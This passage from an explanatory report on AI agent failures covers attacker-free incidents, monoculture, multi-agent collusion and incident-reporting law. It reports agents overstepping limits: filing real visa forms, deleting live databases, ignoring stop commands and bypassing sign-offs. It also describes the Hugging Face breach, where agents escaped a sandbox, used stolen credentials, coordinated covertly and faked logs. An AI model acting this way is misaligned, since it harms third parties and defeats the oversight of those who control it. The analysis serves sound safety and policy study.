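The count of three depends on judgement, because InjecAgent runs its cases in a generic test program and the team assigned each case to the product it most resembled. The finding about attackers does not depend on these assignments, since it follows from how InjecAgent builds its cases.

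InjecAgent was designed to study hidden instructions, so a good score shouldn't be treated as evidence that an agent is safe in general. Kumar and colleagues' detailed comparison covers only one benchmark. Wang and colleagues mention others that score the misuse of tools in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or test whether a model recognises risks in its own past actions, and neither task seems to require an attacker.

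To test for failures without an attacker, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its means of recovery. A test inspired by the visa case could go like this:

1. Give the agent a form to complete on a practice site.
2. Make the practice site fail to load.
3. Leave a realistic copy of the live site within reach, inside the sandbox.
4. Record whether the agent stops, asks for help or submits the form to the copy.
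5. Repeat with different permissions and instructions.

No step contains a malicious instruction. The hard part is choosing the obstacles, because nobody can list every ordinary thing that might go wrong.

### One model, different failures

Wang and colleagues classified their 695 incidents by what broke down between an agent and the people around it, and none of their categories refers to an attacker. Their 12 failure modes fall into three stages. The examples below all come from agents with high autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed.

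| Stage | Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| During the task | Unclear agent role | A bot answered questions on Reddit for a week and nobody noticed |
| | Unclear provenance | A lawsuit alleges that GitHub Copilot reproduces open-source code without attribution |
| | Limited visibility | An agent tidying a desktop removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs |
| | Insufficient control | Replit's agent deleted a live database during a freeze |
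| | Boundary violation | A journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen |
| When something goes wrong | Failure goes undetected | A coding agent's faulty access check ended up in more than 170 apps |
| | No timely intervention | A coding agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | An agent went on deleting emails after repeated commands to stop |
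| | No effective repair | An agent clearing a cache deleted a whole drive partition, and recovery largely failed |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | Over three weeks, people talked a vending agent into giveaways until the business went broke |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | An agent inherited an engineer's permissions and bypassed a two-person sign-off |
| | Unhealthy dependency | A Tesla driver who routinely used Autopilot barely touched the wheel on his fatal trip |

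All 12 modes also occurred at low autonomy, where a person takes part in each step, but they took a different form. A low-autonomy boundary violation might be a photo editor that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait. She could see the result and reject it, whereas the journalist learned about the eggs after the agent had charged his card.

From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task, depending on how much it does between the points where a person is involved. The company that deploys the model decides this, and the user may not know what it chose. One can write the outcome as

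*F*(*m*, *t*, *d*),

where *m* is the model, *t* the task and *d* the deployment setting. A benchmark usually fixes one setting, *d*₀, and so measures *F*(*m*, *t*, *d*₀). That result says little about *F*(*m*, *t*, *d*₁) if the new setting gives the agent a payment card or removes the approval step.

Take the visa form again, with the same model and the same missing practice site:

- If the agent has live internet access and needs no approval, it files the application.
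- If a person has to approve each submission, the reviewer may notice the State Department's address. A reviewer who has approved fifty harmless forms that morning may also click "yes", which would turn the case into a failure that goes undetected.
- If the agent has no live internet access, it reports an error.

A taxonomy that classifies only the model has to put all three under one label, such as "insufficient robustness" or "excessive persistence". This leaves out that two of the outcomes need no change to the model. The approval step also shows why Wang and colleagues do not accept lower autonomy alone as a safeguard.

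The evidence for this conclusion comes from comparing groups of incidents that involved different products, users and years, so the differences between the groups could have other causes. A controlled experiment that ran one model on one task under several settings would be better support. I would still be surprised if the conclusion were wrong, because permissions directly determine what an agent can do.

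Some of the modes are also very broad. Boundary violation, for example, appears in 261 of the 695 incidents and covers both the retouched portrait and the eggs, two cases a safety team would want to separate.

### Do these failures already have names?

An experienced engineer might object that these incidents are nothing new. Security teams have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. On this view, the visa filings happened because a test meant to use practice sites could reach real ones. Amazon's Kiro, the agent that bypassed the two-person sign-off, had been assigned to fix a bug. Wang and colleagues report that it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. It could do so because it had an engineer's elevated permissions, a problem any access-control audit should look for.

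Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity incidents also support the objection. The Next Web reports that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic's remedy for the visa filings was equally conventional. It cut the connection, which works whatever the model's reasons were.

The objection is right about the first thing to fix, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation. A misconfiguration explains what a model could reach but not what it did there. In one follow-up test, Anthropic edited the record of an incident to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged that actual harm was now more likely, but it went on the offensive anyway. That result is not conclusive, because the model may still have thought it was in a simulation. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour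 is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The visa and police cases did less damage but arose from far more ordinary work.

Access control also works poorly for actions that anyone is allowed to take, such as filling in a police tip form. The testers had tried to limit the model by listing forbidden actions, but it did something that was not on the list. A risk taxonomy has the same weakness when it is meant to name every hazard in advance.

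Newer security lists already largely cover these failures, since every record within the scope of OWASP's list for agents fits at least one entry. But some entries are too broad to isolate the cases with no attacker. Under the rule that Kumar and colleagues use, Rogue Agents includes agents that an adversary operates, so someone who searches for that entry will find criminals' tools alongside assistants that went wrong by themselves. The registry itself has a separate label for harmful action without an adversary, although 113 of its 487 records still list "other" as the way the event began.

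### From a name to a test and a record

Testing for these harms lags behind naming them. Since the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic has built one relevant safeguard, a classifier described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It checks for models aggressively probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. These triggers are a new set of entry conditions, and the visa filings might not meet them, because an agent that submits a public form with permission to use the web has not escaped its environment.

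Public records usually lack the information needed to tell an ordinary access-control failure from a problem with the model's behaviour. For 390 of the 487 events in the registry, the public sources do not establish whether a safeguard was present and held. The registry's field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare incidents by approval requirements and background activity, but reports so rarely mention these that they settled for two levels of autonomy.

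Unusually, the developer in the visa case published some of these details. The case still might not qualify for Wang and colleagues' collection, which excludes research findings without a deployed system and events without an actual failure or harm. The filings came from a company's internal test, and officials had not processed the forms, but they did reach a real government website, which an internal test is not supposed to do. The registry, by contrast, can include events without realised harm, so a later edition could list the filings as a safety failure with no attacker.

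## Which risks appear only when several AI systems interact?

The agents that filed real visa forms and sent the police a false tip each acted alone, so a thorough enough test of one agent could have revealed the problem. Other hazards arise only among several systems, and each system can pass its own tests because the harm depends on whether their errors coincide or on how they respond to one another.

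### Five lenders with the same error rate

Suppose five lenders each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of sound applicants, meaning people who would repay their loans, and 100,000 sound applicants apply to all five. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model with the same data, they reject the same people, and 10% of sound applicants cannot borrow anywhere.

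| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in each lender's own audit | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People with at least one wrongful rejection | About 41,000 | 10,000 |
| People whom all five lenders reject | 1 | 10,000 |

The shared model makes the same number of mistakes but concentrates them on fewer people. Someone whom one lender rejects can usually try another, but the 10,000 people in the last row have no other lender to try. As with employers that buy the same hiring model, no single lender's figures reveal this. Comparing the five audits doesn't reveal it either, because each gives only the same figure of 10%.

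In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. This can lead to correlated failures, in which systems fail together because they share a model, data or a supplier, even if they don't communicate.

### How often do systems fail the same people?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure the overlap with a ratio:

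*H* = (share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if errors were independent).

Independent errors give *H* = 1, and the five lenders with a shared model give *H* = 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000. The researchers trained models to make several predictions about people in US census and German credit data, using either the same examples for every model or a separate random sample for each. The error rates were almost identical, but sharing examples generally increased the number of people whom every model failed.

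Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had less consistent effects. In tests on photographs, the failures of models trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models built on a shared foundation model. A common supplier is therefore a reason to check whether systems fail together, but it does not prove that they do.

In the census data, the overlap was also much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a fairness auditor who compared only racial groups would have found little wrong.

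Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for the same effect in commercial products. On one set of speech recordings, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. Independent errors would make all three fail on

0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 ≈ 2.7%

of the recordings. They actually failed together on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. All eleven datasets in the study showed more joint failures than independence would predict.

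Improving one product did little for the worst-served cases. When a company's system got better, cases that both rivals had failed made up 27% of its possible improvements but only about 10% of its newly correct answers. The researchers tested real products on standard test data, so the figures don't measure how many customers got wrong results from every product.

Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A lender that changes suppliers to avoid a monoculture may therefore gain less variety than it expects. *Monoculture Robust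 Learning* (2026) notes that there are often equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, but that standard training seldom produces such variety.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the CVs may have been poor matches for the job.

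Correlated errors can also make a team of agents look more independent than it is. If *N* agents have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the laboratory markets of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ρ was about 0.68 for agents using the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their combined accuracy was 67.6%, against 70.2% for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 specialised agents, warns that a shared base model could turn their apparent diversity into "a single hidden bet".

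### Shared flaws or difficult cases?

Systems can also fail together because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose the five lenders share nothing, but 20% of sound applicants have short credit histories. Each lender independently rejects half of these people and no other sound applicants. Every audit still gives 10%, but the share of people whom all five reject is

0.2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.625%,

which is 625 people instead of one. An analyst who expected only one might wrongly conclude that the lenders were using the same software.

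*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises this objection to the measurements for language models. Garg and Raghavan had each worked on earlier monoculture research, so the criticism comes from within the field. When the three researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

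But correcting for question difficulty can hide a real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed independent because any question they all got wrong counted as difficult. Adding other companies' models made the shared errors visible again. The team could not determine whether question difficulty or monoculture explained the shared errors in the leaderboard data.

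The remedy depends on why the 625 people can't get a loan. Replacing a shared model helps if that model is responsible, but if short credit histories are the problem, the lenders need better information about those applicants, whatever software they use.

Researchers also disagree about whether monoculture is harmful on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that take turns to hire one candidate each. If both use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the second firm has to take the runner-up from a list with the same errors, whereas an independent ranking would give it a separate assessment. They prove that each firm can be better off using the shared algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. This can happen even when the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement, although a sufficiently accurate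 algorithm is still better for both.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that firms could share an algorithm that combines many models, which outperformed separate algorithms in its simulations. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who were hired tended to get jobs they preferred when firms used a single model, because the same people received several offers and could choose between them. These findings are good reasons not to treat every monoculture as a disaster, but they concern averages, which can be good even when a small group has no options at all.

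### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Monoculture is only one multi-agent risk. The fullest account is the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, which covers risks that arise only with several agents or that several agents make much harder to manage. Few frameworks in the MIT repository mention these risks. The report distinguishes three failure modes by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

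| Failure mode | Agents' goals | What people want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Two cars make way for an ambulance, but one pulls left and the other right |
| Conflict | Different, with some overlap | Cooperation | Agents managing fishing boats empty a shared lake |
| Collusion | Different, with some overlap | Competition | Rival shops' pricing agents keep prices high |

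Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** one agent knows something that another does not, and may have a reason to hide it.
- **Network effects:** errors spread along connections, or many agents depend on one model.
- **Selection pressures:** training or competition favours agents that deceive or exploit others.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents react to one another's reactions, which can produce a feedback loop.
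- **Commitment and trust:** agents can't make believable promises, or they carry out threats that no longer make sense.
- **Emergent agency:** a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** attackers combine several agents, or use one to compromise others.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors overlap and may be incomplete. The five lenders fit under network effects but not under any of the three failure modes, because their models aren't designed to cooperate or compete with one another.

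Of the three modes, miscoordination should become less common as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent can pursue its owner's interests more effectively at other people's expense. Making each agent faithful to its owner does not solve this, since the owners may want incompatible things.

### A cascade in the stock market

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented example of destabilising dynamics outside a laboratory. It involved trading programs much simpler than today's AI agents. According to the official investigation, parts of which FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes, the crash developed like this:

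1. At 2:32 p.m., on an already nervous day, a mutual fund's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the fund, high-frequency traders and others were all selling. High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell extremely quickly. The price of the futures fell by about 3%.
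3. Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
4. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly back and forth. They traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more.
5. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

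Trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. Suppose volume rises from 50,000 contracts a minute to 150,000 because programs are selling the same contracts to one another. A program set to sell 9% of volume would increase its sales from 4,500 contracts a minute to 13,500, even though no new long-term buyers had arrived. The extra selling can then cause more rapid trading, which increases the program's sales again.

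*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's audit records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded the same way as on the previous three days. A test of one of their programs on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing unusual. A careful reviewer could have objected to the fund's program, which was set to sell $4.1 billion of contracts without a price limit. But its selling alone doesn't explain the hot-potato trading or why the crash spread to shares.

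### Pricing algorithms

Two shops' pricing agents could gradually raise prices without anyone telling them to, and there is evidence that something similar has happened at German petrol stations. In an invented example, two stations each earn €100 a day at a high price and €60 at a low one. A station that undercuts its rival earns €150 a day until the rival matches the price. Both then stay at the low price for five days before returning to the high one.

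- If the rival takes seven days to respond, undercutting gains 7 × €50 = €350 and then loses 5 × €40 = €200, so it pays.
- If the rival's software responds within a tenth of a day, undercutting gains €5 and loses €200, so it does not pay.

Fast software can therefore remove the reason to compete on price, even if the stations never communicate. In computer simulations, some algorithms have learned by trial and error to keep prices high and temporarily punish rivals that undercut them. Other combinations of algorithms increase competition, so simulations alone can't establish what happens in a real market.

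Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. To separate the software's effect from other differences between stations, they used adoption across each station's brand to predict whether it would adopt.

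Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report these effects on margins, the difference between the retail price and the station's costs:

| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| All adopting stations | About +15% |
| Stations without local competitors | No increase found |
| Two or three stations, only some of which adopted | No increase found |
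| Two or three stations, all of which adopted | Almost +40% |

The second and third rows come from Assad and colleagues' summary of their findings. Hammond and colleagues quote 28% for markets with two stations, which comes from an earlier version of the study. The margin is only part of the pump price, so the price drivers paid rose by a much smaller percentage. If a station had been earning 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add about 3 cents.

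This pattern is strong evidence that the interaction matters, because software that merely helped each station understand its customers should also have benefited stations without competitors. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. But the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour and could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

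### Experiments with language-model agents

Evidence on interacting language models comes mostly from laboratories. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without the special training. Each specialised model had learned a reasonable rule, so testing it only among cars that followed the same rule would have made it look safe.

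In another of their experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first a model could answer about 96% of factual questions from the text. After eight rewrites it could answer fewer than 60%. If the losses were spread evenly, each rewrite preserved about 94% of the correct answers from the version before. An editor might accept that for one rewrite, but the losses compound:

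0.96 × 0.94⁸ ≈ 0.59.

Conflict is harder to demonstrate with such a small experiment, because agents need time to respond to one another. The GovSim benchmark, which Hammond and colleagues describe, has agents share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution over many rounds. Even the most advanced of the 15 models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of cases. An agent that took slightly too much could lead others to take more.

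These experiments show that such failures are possible, but their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems because the driving and rewriting tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Real drivers also have to follow local rules, and a news site could go back to the original article before each rewrite.

The newer experiments in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) isolate the effect of interaction more carefully. Across 15 scenarios, they keep the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed and vary only features of the group, such as who can communicate with whom or how rewards work. If a failure appears only under one arrangement, the individual agents' instructions can't explain the difference. A company could use the same method before deployment by testing its agents separately, then together, then together with one connection removed.

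### Who would notice, and who could act?

Most of these hazards are visible to at least one profession, but only if it looks beyond a single system or company.

| Hazard | Evidence | Field most likely to notice | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many firms reject the same people | Test data and simulations | Fairness, if auditors compare individuals across firms | A regulator or a shared supplier |
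| Trading programs amplify a crash | Field | Enterprise risk, at firms that lose money; catastrophic risk, if the damage is large enough | Exchanges and financial regulators |
| Pricing software weakens competition | Field and simulations | Probably none of the six | Competition authorities |
| Agents follow incompatible rules | Laboratory | Reliability, if engineers test the systems together | Whoever sets the common rules |
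| Errors accumulate along a chain | Laboratory | Reliability, if one organisation runs the chain | That organisation |
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Laboratory | Enterprise risk, at firms that depend on it | Whoever controls access to it |

Pricing is the hardest case for the six fields. The software works, it needs no personal data, and all customers may pay more. An enterprise-risk manager might record the higher margin as a success, unless a lawsuit seemed likely. Security and privacy specialists have little reason to notice any of the six hazards unless someone attacks the agents or personal data leaks. For example, malicious instructions can spread from agent to agent, which would concern a security team.

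Specialists in other fields have studied these effects for years. Financial regulators know about cascades, competition authorities know about collusion, and system-safety engineers use methods such as STPA to analyse several controllers at once. This suggests that AI developers need to borrow existing tools more than they need a new category of risk. The existing theory largely applies to AI agents, but the tools depend on conditions that many groups of agents don't meet.

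After the flash crash, an advisory committee made 14 recommendations, including extending temporary changes to trading rules, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A trading pause works because orders pass through an exchange that can measure a sudden price movement and halt all trading at once. A company running 50 agents on its own platform could copy this fairly easily, such as by pausing them all if deletions rose tenfold in a minute. Agents from different companies on the open web have no equivalent of an exchange. Hammond and colleagues suggest identifiers for agents, ways to undo their actions, and staggered model updates, but somebody would have to persuade or compel the companies to adopt them.

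Clark and Ershov explain that most competition laws focus on communication between companies, so a firm that independently adopts pricing software usually breaks no law, even if prices rise. They suggest that regulators test an algorithm in advance by simulating a rival's price cut and checking whether it retaliates. This test should also work well for language-model agents, because it requires only their responses. They also suggest looking for collusive rules in the code, but this would be less useful for a language model, because its pricing strategy may not exist as a readable rule.

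STPA can in principle cover all the agents in a market, but the analyst has to know which systems belong in the diagram and what each can do. Competitors have little reason to share that information.

The field evidence also depends on unusually good records. Investigators could reconstruct the flash crash from the exchange's audit trail, and the petrol study used prices that German stations must disclose. Few other groups of AI systems leave such complete public records, so the lack of field evidence about them is only weak evidence that they are safe.

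Kim and colleagues point out that New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, while correlations between different firms' algorithms remain relatively unexplored. A regulator could link the five lenders' application records to find people whom all of them had rejected, but linking is one of the privacy threats on LINDDUN's list. The regulator could avoid linking records by sending the same invented applications to all five lenders, much as Toups and colleagues compared three companies' systems on the same recordings.

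## Which incidents does no reporting duty cover?

Reporting laws for AI incidents define which events must be reported, who must report them and by when. The conditions under which the duty applies are its reporting threshold, and the law doesn't require companies to disclose events below it.

By July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

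### Triggers and deadlines

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", and Sidhu and colleagues quote the four kinds:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
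2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the threshold for the second kind as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

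The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, replaces the early version's casualty threshold with California's definition.

The EU's AI Act contains two duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Both concern a "serious incident", which the Act defines as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

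- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines to Article 55 and treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable too.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes an older reporting duty that doesn't mention AI. It defines a personal-data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access. The organisation in charge of the data must notify the authorities unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

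| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Is actual harm necessary? | Are near misses covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, except for deception | Only deception that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
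| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Yes, or a serious cybersecurity breach | No |
| GDPR | Organisations in charge of personal data | 72 hours where feasible | No, a risk to people is enough | Only if something actually happened to the data |

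The first four duties depend on the kind of AI involved, and the GDPR duty depends on the kind of data. The same mistake can therefore be reportable in a credit-scoring system but exempt in a coding agent.

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 defines an incident or malfunction broadly, according to the law firm Hunton, and includes misclassifications, drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. But the incident must still lead to one of the listed harms, and another firm, A&O Shearman, reports that a violation of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale. The draft gives discriminatory recruitment software as an example, but it is unclear whether a tool that wrongly rejected 25 qualified Black applicants at one employer would qualify. Article 73 will probably apply to few systems before December 2027, because the rules for high-risk uses have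 been postponed until then.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents ran on two of OpenAI's models, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the classifiers that block risky cyber activity in its products. It describes the breach roughly as follows:

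1. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found an unknown flaw in a piece of supporting software and used it to get online.
2. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.
3. They used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter its servers, and took the answers from its live database.

OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". The OECD's monitor also counts it as an incident, and its *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) adds that nobody stole customer data.

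The public learned about the breach from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. OpenAI says its security team noticed the anomalous activity internally. The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach with OpenAI's permission, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Some agents faked parts of their activity logs. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) describes a collective of model instances sharing exploits rather than one rogue agent. The breach is an example of both unprompted action and interaction between agents, but none of the five duties addresses how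 many agents were involved.

### Why California didn't require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

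The first three kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out, because the breach injured nobody and caused nothing like a billion dollars in damage. Arnold and Llerena split the fourth into three conditions and find each of them uncertain:

- **Deception of the developer.** The models got round restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have tried every available way to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside had established whether the agents hid what they did.
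- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** The breach happened during an evaluation, but one that was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not deception. This condition is arguably met.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Better hacking makes a catastrophe more feasible, but so do most improvements in AI. A breach with no injuries and little financial damage is a long way from mass casualties.

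The evidence of faked logs came out in late August, after both their article and Snow's testimony, and it makes the first condition considerably easier to meet. The third condition is still in doubt. A developer may need a long investigation to learn whether an event shows a higher catastrophic risk, but officials need the report to know there is something to investigate.

The law also leaves out a loss of control that hurts nobody. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach and similar incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, SB 53's third category would cover only those events in which someone died or was injured.

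The lawsuit relies on the state's ban on unfair and unlawful business practices rather than on SB 53. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. So an event below the reporting threshold can still have legal consequences, but the state had to use subpoenas to get information. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering them with little beyond public material and redacted messages.

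State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI opposed it but now wants a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters thinks this probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the legal news service MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear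 what this means for a model that escapes from a closed test.

Whether there was a duty to report may depend on which model did what. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so its provider had duties under the Act, as the trade association DIGITAL SME points out. But OpenAI has said that the unreleased prototype was mainly responsible. If the prototype had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would be weaker, even if the damage to Hugging Face had been the same.

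Two other incidents from the spring fall further below the threshold. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. Agents also targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, though OpenAI says it could not confirm that they tried to exploit security flaws there. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI had formally reported neither incident. This conflicts with The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites a Commission spokesperson confirming a report on the wiki.

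The wiki takeover caused no measurable harm. The Next Web observes that such misbehaviour has no obvious reporting deadline, because the code's deadlines start from a cybersecurity breach or a serious harm. A deadline would also have been little use here, since OpenAI's monitoring missed the takeover and outside researchers discovered it. Similarly, Anthropic took until late September to detect the false tip its model sent to the Philadelphia police in July.

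The Commission is still looking into the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents there had been and where these had affected the EU. A broader reporting duty would already have produced this information.

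### Four events under the same rules

The table shows how the duties apply to the breach and to three other cases: the visa forms that Anthropic's model filed on a live government site, the database that Replit's agent deleted, and the gradual loss of workers' skills. The entries are interpretations of the rules, and no court has ruled on any of them.

| Event | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55, with the code | GDPR |
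|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Officials say no; uncertain because of the deception clause | No, this was not a high-risk use | Reported; lawyers dispute whether it was compulsory | Only if the agents reached personal data, and then Hugging Face would report |
| Visa-form filings | No injury and no known deception of the developer | No, filling in a form for an applicant is not a high-risk use | Probably not, because there was no serious harm | Probably not; it would take real people's data and a link to the EU |
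| Replit deletion | No injury, and Replit is not a frontier developer | No, coding is not a high-risk use | Probably not, because Lemkin recovered the data | Possibly, if EU law applied to the executives' records |
| Gradual loss of skill | No | Not until it contributes to a listed harm | Not until it contributes to a listed harm | No |

The GDPR's reporting duty, which wasn't written for AI, is the only one that might cover the Replit deletion. The GDPR covers accidental losses as well as attacks, so it doesn't matter that nobody told the agent to delete anything. The data's owner could still argue that the loss posed little risk to the executives, since the records were business information and he got them back. The duty would not cover the loss of a database of product designs, because those aren't personal data.

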